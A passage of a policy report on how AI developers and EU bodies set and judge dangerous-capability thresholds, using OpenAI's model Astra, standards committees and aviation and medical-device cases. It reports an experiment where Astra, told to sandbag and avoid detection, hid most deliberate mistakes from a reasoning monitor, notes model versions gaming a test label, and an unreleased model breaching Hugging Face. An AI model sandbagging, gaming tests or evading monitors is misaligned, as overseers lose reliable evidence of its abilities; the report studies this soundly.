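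The proxies for Critical biological capability are less direct. OpenAI uses four tests in which the model predicts the results of experiments, such as how a change to a protein affects its function. Three of them are new and use unpublished data, so the model cannot remember the answers. OpenAI acknowledges that setting thresholds for those three was difficult. It relied on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, in one case, a calculated baseline. Astra scored 0.40 on the protein-function test, below the threshold of 0.60, and also fell short on the other three.

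Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI retired two tests for Critical biological capability, one of them partly because some versions of the model had used a label in the test software to infer how many correct answers to expect. It still reported Astra's results on both tests, which were far below the pass marks. Reporting them helps because a developer could otherwise hide a bad result by changing its tests just before a decision.

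### Refusals counted as successes

The multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge shows how much a scoring rule can matter. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63.33%), which is below the 80% pass mark. When OpenAI also counted the model's 16 refusals and evasive answers as successes, the total rose to 54 (90%).

A model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge. Someone might later trick it into answering, or obtain a copy and remove its safety training. Counting every refusal as correct gives the highest score the model could have reached on those questions, so the method errs on the side of caution.

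There are at least two alternatives. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of the calculation. On this test, that would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or about 86%. This method assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, but those might be the hardest or most dangerous ones. A developer can also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. This measures the ability directly, as OpenAI did for the Critical biology tests.

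| Scoring rule | Result | Above the 80% pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as wrong | 63% | No |
| Refusals left out | 86% | Yes |
| Refusals count as correct | 90% | Yes |

Two developers could run this test on the same model, get the same answers and report opposite results because they scored refusals differently. Readers could meaningfully compare the scores only if both developers had published their rule for refusals. The Code requires companies to describe how they scored their evaluations and elicited the model's abilities, but it does not prescribe a rule for refusals.

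A model might also give wrong answers deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Testers can count refusals, but a deliberate mistake looks like an ordinary one. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging if Astra attempted it.

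This result weakens any argument that relies on a low score. It doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative, because Astra was following instructions in this experiment. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and OpenAI's framework allows a cautious upper estimate where testers can't overcome it. Neither document explains how to calculate that estimate when nobody can tell which answers were deliberate mistakes.

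### How much effort to put into elicitation

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. The company still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

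The number of attempts is one of the simplest choices and has a large effect. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in five is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, or 83%.

A developer could accurately report either 30% or 83%. For cyberattacks, the higher figure is usually more relevant because an attacker can often try again easily, but the lower one may be a better guide if a failed attempt would alert the victim. OpenAI's system card gives single-attempt and four-attempt results for one benchmark on analysing compiled programs. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks.

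A test's time limit can also change its result. Astra needed 29 hours for its first success against the browser, so it would have failed a test with a one-day limit.

### Ruling a capability in or out

On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. By 1 September, it believed that Astra had it, a conclusion that needs different evidence from the first.

Proxy tests are generally better at ruling a capability out. Suppose a truly dangerous model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass it 40% of the time because the questions are only loosely related to the danger. Suppose also that before the test, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is dangerous. (All these figures are invented.) If the model fails, the probability falls to

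0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60) ≈ 8%.

If it passes, the probability rises only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%.

It is therefore quite reassuring when a model fails the test. When a model passes, a lot of doubt remains, and the developer can either run slower, more realistic tests, as OpenAI did with its browser and operating-system assessments, or apply the safeguards without waiting for proof. OpenAI did both with Astra.

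A company's rule for inconclusive test results can matter more than its pass mark. Given the same results, a company that applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out a capability will act early and sometimes unnecessarily, while one that waits for proof will act late.

### Who makes the final determination

Under OpenAI's framework, staff report test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, and the indicative thresholds don't automatically determine its decision. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. It bases this decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

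It makes sense to let experts override a score, because a benchmark can be contaminated, as ExploitBench probably was. Under a mechanical rule, its 100% would have counted as proof. But experts could also use an override to dismiss an inconvenient score, and outsiders can only tell which happened if the company publishes the score, the pass mark and its reasons.

OpenAI's system card states pass marks for the biology tests but not for the cyber benchmarks. On a test of AI self-improvement, Astra fixed 78.05% of a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research. The card describes this as below the indicative threshold for High but doesn't state the threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it Astra scored.

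Unlike the Critical threshold for cyber, the one for self-improvement contains a number. A model reaches it if it speeds up AI research so much that a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The framework gives the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement. The time is easy to check, but someone would still have to decide which later models were as big a step forward as o3. Because a measurement over several months arrives late, the framework also includes an earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", though that phrase is as open to interpretation as "many hardened systems".

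### How OpenAI connects its practice to the Code

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, says the company's safety practices are in line with the EU rules. It refers readers to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* for the details rather than going through the Code's measures one by one. OpenAI (2026) had published that framework on 28 May to explain publicly how it meets both the Code and California's SB 53.

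| Requirement in the Code | OpenAI's published approach |
|---|---|
| Assess the four listed risks | Covers all four |
| Define measurable tiers | Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control |
| Add a safety margin | Has treated a threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule this out |
| Use state-of-the-art evaluations | Automated proxy tests, with further evidence from experts and outside evaluators |
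| Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | No release without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high |

The safety margin is a rule about doubtful cases, whereas BMW's safety factor *k* is a number that an outsider could compare with another manufacturer's. The Code permits either form, as long as the margin is appropriate.

For cyber offence, Tier 3 of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical definition almost word for word, but the two documents define serious harm very differently. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. This lower limit might call for a lower capability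 threshold, since a model could presumably help cause $1 billion in damage without being able to break into many hardened systems. OpenAI could answer that Tier 2, which matches its High threshold, already triggers safeguards against such harm.

Astra's designation created another difficulty because Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. Astra meets the definition of Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's published document. OpenAI would need a fourth tier, perhaps for a model that can defeat the best-defended networks while their defenders are actively responding.

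OpenAI has published no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release addresses most of this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since an influence campaign depends heavily on who runs it and how many people it reaches. But the Code lets companies replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside its list of four, and manipulation is on that list. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, which may contain tiers that the public summary leaves out.

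OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. The announcement followed the evidence about Astra and an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was already under way.

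No new version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it specifies suitable safeguards and security controls. In that version, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI paused some training and strengthened its controls before the release, but it described the new safeguards in blog posts and the system card, so the framework still contains no standard for what a Critical model requires.

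## Who decides what counts as enough evidence?

OpenAI's leaders made the final decision that Astra's safeguards were good enough, and the EU AI Act did not require anyone's approval before the release. Others can review such a decision later, but in general, people with more authority to overrule a developer know less about its model.

| Who | What they decide | What they know | Who pays them | Who can overrule them |
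|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | Tests, settings and pass marks | More about the model than anyone else | The developer | Company leaders |
| Developer's leaders and board | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | What staff report to them | The developer | Regulators and courts, usually after release |
| Industry groups | Which methods to recommend | What member companies share | Member companies | Nobody directly, but members can ignore them |
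| Standards committees | Terms, measures and procedures | Their members' fields | Mostly the members' employers | The European Commission, by refusing to cite a standard |
| Certifiers and notified bodies | Whether a company or product meets a standard | Documents, interviews and sometimes tests | The company under assessment | The authorities that accredit or designate them |
| Outside evaluators | What their own tests show | Whatever the developer lets them see | Often the developer | The developer, which can reject their conclusions |
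| Regulators | Whether the developer has complied | Submitted documents and anything they demand | Mostly the public | Courts |
| Courts | What the law means | What the parties present | The public | Higher courts and legislatures |

### Developers and industry groups

A safety team knows things that may never reach a report, such as which settings raised a score and which tests it tried and dropped. It also works for the company that wants to sell the model, so proposing another month of testing means asking its employer to postpone income. That doesn't always lead to lenient decisions, because developers can lose customers and face lawsuits when their products cause harm. OpenAI, for example, accepted delays when it treated Astra as Critical. But a company that considers only its own losses will do too little to prevent a large disaster, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

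In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is slightly overstated for companies that have signed the Code, since they must justify their criteria and methods to the AI Office. But a company can justify every test it ran without mentioning one it considered and rejected.

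Developers also agree on methods among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members fund it. The forum publishes reports on testing frontier models and designing safety frameworks. It can't force members to follow them, but there is a good case for treating a method that all members accept as best practice under the Code, even if it doesn't meet the stricter "state of the art" duty.

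### Who sits on the European standards committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list for JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act's harmonised standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched online for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) and identified 143 people who described themselves as members or whom others described as involved.

| Group | People identified | Share |
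|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Most of the names came from LinkedIn, where consultants have a business reason to advertise their committee work. The Commission told the campaigners that more than 200 experts took part. If the total was exactly 200, corporations and consultancies could have held from 39% to 68% of the places, depending on where the 57 unidentified experts worked.

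The European Commission described the committee's membership differently in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a committee questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The membership probably didn't change that quickly. It seems more likely that the questionnaire classified people differently, perhaps by counting self-employed consultants as independents, or that fewer company experts answered it. The results are on a restricted platform, so outsiders can't check.

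The number of seats is only a rough guide to influence. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch AI committee, while civil society held two of the 89 on the British one. Four EU-funded organisations represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests at JTC 21, but they can't vote. Most of the experts in a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes.

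Some evidence points the other way. Small Business Standards, one of the four organisations, leads the working group responsible for the risk-management and quality-management standards. According to an expert interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory, large American companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the Act's quality-management standard, but the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. The dispute still delayed the work by more than a year.

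The Commission defends industry's role mainly on the grounds that companies have the expertise. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialists, many of whom work for companies, and companies are the main users of the results. It also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

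This argument is good for technical questions, such as how to match a detector's boxes with the true ones, but much weaker for a question like how many pupils may receive a wrong exam grade. An engineer can estimate that number and what reducing it would take, but has no special knowledge of how many wrong grades are acceptable. The people whom Pouget and Zuhdi describe as reluctant to set thresholds for fundamental rights seem to have recognised this. However, when the committee leaves the threshold open, the provider sets it, and the provider has an even more direct interest in the answer.

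The Commission can overrule the committee by refusing to cite a standard. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but don't draft anything, and it says it can't interfere with technical content that fits the law. Its review checklist covers whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. A strict reviewer might struggle to reconcile the first criterion with a risk-management standard that lets each provider set its own acceptable level of risk.

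The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she suggested ways for it to encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

### Company tests in place of agreed standards

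Developers of frontier models don't yet have a harmonised standard to follow and largely rely on their own tests instead. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that companies and governments treat such tests as if they were standards. Abdu and Jacobs use a definition from NIST, the US standards agency, under which a standard is an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by subject experts and usually approved by a recognised body.

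In other industries, people typically agree on a standard and then evaluate products against it. A ladder inspector checks the spacing of the rungs against a figure that someone else has set. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the evaluation comes first and replaces the agreement. OpenAI, for example, chose both its virology test and the 31% pass mark. A developer can pick the benchmarks that suit it, because many are available and there is little consensus about which to use. It can also become known as an authority on child safety or elections just by publishing tests on them.

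Their evidence comes mostly from policy documents, company web pages and earlier scholarship, so it shows how people talk about evaluations better than it shows how often regulators have accepted them as proof. Their complaint that evaluations bypass experts in the relevant field doesn't apply to every test, since OpenAI based the pass mark for its virology test on experts' scores. But those scores can't determine how much help for would-be attackers the public should tolerate.

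Abdu and Jacobs want standards to be agreed before evaluations take place, with procedures that represent the public interest. They don't expect this to remove the political disagreements, and JTC 21's experience supports their caution. Its drafts still leave the most contentious numbers open, despite its formal procedures for reaching consensus.

### Certifiers and outside evaluators

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under an EU law. Like a certifier, it is usually chosen and paid by the company it assesses. Assessors may lose clients if they are known for being strict, and may lose their accreditation or designation if they are too lenient, but only if an authority notices. Notified bodies matter most for AI in products such as medical devices. Among the uses in Annex III of the AI Act, only biometric systems can require one.

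Frontier developers more often use specialist evaluators, such as Irregular and SecureBio, both of which tested Astra. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside assessments add independence, different methods and credibility that internal tests often can't provide. But an evaluator can only examine what the developer makes available.

The Code requires independent outside evaluations in addition to internal ones, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. A developer's obligation can therefore depend on who counts as qualified and independent, which the AI Office has begun to define.

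### How the Commission interprets the Code

The AI Office aims to create a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to test models for systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, and the document was published with the workshop report in October.

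The aims of using qualified evaluators and using independent ones can conflict. Suppose one company has tested ten frontier models but earns 70% of its income from a single developer, while a university group has no commercial ties but has never tested a frontier model. The company would score well on qualifications and the university group on independence. If the AI Office demanded high scores on both, there might be too few evaluators, and more developers could use the exception for developers that fail to find one. If it allowed a high score on one to make up for a low score on the other, it might accept the company despite its financial dependence on one developer.

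The AI Office also consulted people with a stake in the result. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited applicants with experience of evaluating general-purpose models or a record of influential work on AI governance. Some of them may later receive scores under the system they discussed. As with JTC 21, excluding everyone with a stake would have excluded much of the expertise.

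A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. This access could reveal tests that a safety team dropped, which a short outside evaluation would probably miss. But evaluators who spend months inside a company may grow close to the people they are assessing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. It also asks who should grade evaluators, what they may publish, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay their findings.

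The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) gives a more detailed interpretation of Commitment 8 of the Code, which concerns the developer's internal organisation. Measure 8.1 requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The other two measures concern resources and a healthy risk culture.

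The report uses the usual methods of EU legal interpretation. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have a practical effect. It then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries. It sets out priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

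If a company gives one executive both ownership of cyber risk and responsibility for assurance, it has complied on a very literal reading, because someone holds each responsibility. But the purpose of assurance is to check the work of the people who manage the risk, and an executive checking their own work would have little practical effect. A purposive reading would therefore probably require two people.

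The AI Act is binding law, and the Court of Justice has the final say on its meaning. None of these other documents is binding. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the text published by the European Commission. A report on how to read the Code is even further removed from the law. The EU's catalogue lists the Commission's digital department as the report's author, which gives it more authority than an outside study but doesn't make it formal guidelines. The AI Office describes its workshop report as its current views, which may change.

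They could still have considerable practical influence. In a 2005 cartel case, *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't depart from its published guidelines on fines without giving reasons compatible with principles such as equal treatment. A company that had followed the Commitment 8 checklist might try a similar argument, though a report would be a weaker basis for it than formal guidelines. Most companies will probably follow the checklist anyway, because that is cheaper than a dispute with the regulator that wrote it.

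### How procedures can become proof of compliance

Courts usually see a case long after a company has chosen its procedures. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that by then the procedures may have changed what the law means in practice. Under her theory of legal endogeneity, organisations respond to a vague law by creating visible policies and offices, which managers and compliance professionals spread as the normal way to comply. Judges eventually accept these as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they work.

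Edelman's main example was American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but didn't specify what employers had to do to prevent it. In a 1992 article, she used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how they adopted anti-discrimination offices and rules. In 1999, she, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger showed that personnel professionals had promoted internal grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits before courts gave that idea much support. The Supreme Court strengthened the protection in 1998, when it ruled that an employer could defend itself in some harassment cases by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure.

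In the most direct test, *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges mentioned an employer's procedures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them without examining whether they were adequate. Deference became more common over time.

The study can't show how often employers with such procedures still discriminated. Written opinions also leave out most disputes that settle, and a judge may leave a procedure unexamined because nobody challenged it. Some procedures do work. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces in 2006 and found that diversity training was among the least effective ways to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making particular people responsible for progress produced the broadest gains. This is mildly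 encouraging for Commitment 8, which also assigns responsibility, although choosing managers is very different from controlling a dangerous model.

Edelman's theory suggests that a regulator applying the Code could find all four responsibilities on an organisation chart and infer that the company manages its risks well, without checking whether the person in charge of assurance has ever stopped or delayed a release. The AI Office is better placed to avoid this mistake than most judges, because it employs specialists and can evaluate models itself. No court seems to have ruled on evidence under the Code by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether judges will defer to such procedures.

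### Two failures of delegated checking

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess PIP's quality system. The Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt* records eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

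The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. This left a serious gap, since an assessor that checks only paperwork may never find such evidence. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The EU's 2017 medical-device rules now require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

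An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is in a similar position to TÜV Rheinland, because it mainly assesses a management system and the client pays. An AI developer could also deceive an assessor by submitting one version of a model and releasing another. Comparing the files would expose that, just as a chemical test could have exposed the wrong silicone. The analogy with PIP fails when an honest developer has chosen a weak threshold. An unannounced visit wouldn't help then, because there is often no approved level of AI risk to check against, as there was an approved gel for PIP's implants.

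The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer parallel for decisions inside a developer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer still pays them. One MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had responded to faulty data from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

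An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little involved to assess it independently. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, then made it more powerful without submitting certification documents detailing the change. A House committee's investigation the same year cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

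Safety staff at frontier AI developers face a similar conflict between their employer's schedule and their own judgement, and a regulator that relies on their reports could miss a late change to a model, as the FAA did. But Boeing's employees applied detailed public requirements, using authority that the FAA could withdraw. Safety staff at an AI company largely apply the company's own criteria, and no EU authority has to approve the model before release.

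Delegation has also been defended on practical grounds. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Congress kept delegation in 2020, but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work. The Code lets AI developers choose the people who hold the equivalent responsibilities.

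## How much do interpretations of the same requirement differ?

Two developers can comply with the same measure in the Code but send the AI Office evidence that the office can't compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this problem in tests of biological risk. Developers use different methods, compare their models with different baselines and report results in different formats. GovAI attributes these differences to the considerable discretion that the current requirements leave developers.

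Developers can differ on each of the five choices that turn a standard into evidence, from defining the danger to judging whether the evidence is enough. Differences in how they define the danger can matter more than differences in how they test for it, because one company may ignore something that another treats as unacceptable. Two companies that test for the same danger in different ways may both be doing a good job.

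### Different definitions of the danger

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of the frameworks have capability thresholds, and all nine cover biological weapons in some form. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five frameworks with international risk-management standards and finds that companies set different thresholds for the same risk.

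The table draws on both comparisons. It shows the wording in use in 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

| Company and level | Who gets help, and with what | Evidence that triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, with making or obtaining and using CBRN weapons | A first assessment, then fuller tests where needed | A matching set of security and deployment standards |
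| OpenAI, High | Novices, with creating known biological or chemical threats | Proxy tests, which an internal group weighs | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Microsoft, High | Medium-skilled people with known CBRN threats, or experts with new ones | Early warning signs, then a deeper assessment | Safeguards, then a second assessment before the release decision |
| Meta, high | Groups of various skill levels, with attack scenarios that Meta has written | The amount of help towards a scenario | No release |

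Suppose a model gives biologists with doctorates meaningful help in developing a new threat but doesn't help beginners. It reaches High under Microsoft's wording but not under OpenAI's, which concerns novices. It reaches OpenAI's Critical level only if the new threat is "highly dangerous". It also falls outside Anthropic's CBRN-3, and the next level up, CBRN-4, concerns help for state weapons programmes.

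A model that helped experts with new threats would probably help beginners with old ones too, so the wording may matter less than this example suggests. But the wording also affects what a company tests. A company worried about novices would recruit beginners for its studies, while one worried about experts would need different participants and a different task.

The standards that might settle such questions define even the basic term "risk" differently. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while ISO 14971, the medical device standard, defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A delayed product launch could count as a risk under ISO 31000 but not under ISO 14971.

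### Different measures and baselines

Most of these thresholds concern uplift, the extra ability that a model gives someone. The size of the uplift depends on the baseline it is measured against. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI.

In an invented example, beginners complete a harmless practice task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 25% of the time with AI models already on sale, and 30% of the time with a new model. The new model triples their success rate compared with 2021, but adds five percentage points to what they could achieve with models already on sale. Using the 2021 baseline prevents a company from releasing a long series of models that each add only a little, while using the current baseline gives a better idea of what withholding the new model would achieve.

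Google DeepMind's threshold is also based on the additional expected harm "at severe scale" that a model's help would cause, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a person becomes able to do. To get from ability to expected harm, someone has to estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

Baselines also affect how readers understand test scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, and readers could see that it was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores on the same six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was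 plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, which makes its results look much more serious.

Even this comparison isn't entirely fair to the human experts, because on one test, which covered virology troubleshooting, they answered a harder version than the model did.

### Different test methods

The same virology test can be given in different question formats, and the choice can matter. OpenAI's report on o3 used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended one in which the model has to identify every correct answer.

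| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

o3 appeared to be no better at virology than its predecessor in the easier format, but it was clearly better in the harder one. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, so that it could no longer separate the two models. OpenAI disclosed which format it had used, and it published its report before SecureBio made its recommendation. But a reader who knew only the name of the test could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

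A working group on biological evaluations at NTI (2026), a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, treats every result as a fact about one system tested under one procedure. The system includes the model and its tools, settings and safeguards. The procedure includes the tasks, the evaluators' access and resources, the scoring and the baseline. Changing any of these can change the score.

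By that reasoning, a company that offers a model in several versions needs several results. According to GovAI, biological evaluations have mostly covered the standard public version. Developers have paid less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, in which approved users may get a model with fewer restrictions. A low-risk result for the public version gives little reassurance about a version that refuses fewer requests.

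Outsiders could allow for many of these differences if developers described them fully. Reed and colleagues checked the three reports against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. All three reports included a version of the virology test, but only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals, and it was also the only one to leave out the human scores. No report fully described how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, so readers couldn't tell how much of a difference in scores came from the models and how much from the testers' methods.

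Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has generally become more detailed. For example, OpenAI's card for Astra explains where its biology pass marks came from. But GovAI's report shows that comparison was still difficult in October 2026.

### Different pass marks

Ziosi and colleagues cite aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, which is less than one per billion flight hours. Frontier AI frameworks mostly describe a situation to avoid instead, and they seldom explain why the threshold lies where it does or connect it to the likelihood or severity of harm. Without that connection, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's High represents the same amount of risk as Microsoft's, or even whether High means the same for cyberattacks as for biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise describes a lack of clear methods for defining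 acceptable risk and linking capabilities to it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They also report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

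Specialists surveyed in late 2024 agreed most about the general qualities AI thresholds should have and about who should be involved in setting them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 379 specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average rating, 1.56. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest, −1.43. On average, participants also disagreed that governments alone should set them, though less strongly (−0.42).

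Participants agreed less on what a threshold should look like. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. One of the questions that divided participants most was whether capability thresholds should determine when a company pauses development. Participants from outside the private sector tended to favour deriving capability thresholds from an unacceptable level of risk (average 0.70), while those from companies were neutral (average −0.08).

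The survey measures experts' opinions about thresholds, not whether they would apply a threshold the same way. Two experts could both strongly agree that companies should justify their thresholds but reject each other's justifications.

### Different judgements of whether the evidence is enough

A direct way to measure disagreement would be to give several assessors the same file, have them judge it independently and compare their verdicts. No published study seems to have done this and reported an agreement score for a real AI safety case, a frontier safety framework or an ISO/IEC 42001 audit file, though two studies of related tasks come fairly close.

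Their scores need a short explanation, because simple percentages can mislead. Suppose two auditors each pass 90% of files at random, without opening them. They will agree on 82% of the files by luck, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The two lazy auditors would score 0, and two auditors who always agreed would score 1. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of assessors. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

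#### Legal experts and the AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used 120 excerpts from the kind of technical documentation a provider might write to show that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act. A language model wrote the excerpts about fictional systems because hardly any real documentation is public. Six people with legal training rated the excerpts, three per excerpt, from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act.

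Alpha was 0.651, so the experts disagreed about 35% as much as they would have by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement and too low to support strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one of whom tended to score about 0.9 points lower than their colleagues and the other 0.6 points higher. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. A provider could expect a score about 1.5 points lower, on a five-point scale, from the first of these assessors than from the second.

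On average, the experts disagreed most about Article 10, on data, and Article 15, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The largest single disagreement was over the risk management of a credit-scoring system, which one expert scored 1 and the other two scored 5. The median score is 5, so anyone who saw only the median would think compliance was almost certain.

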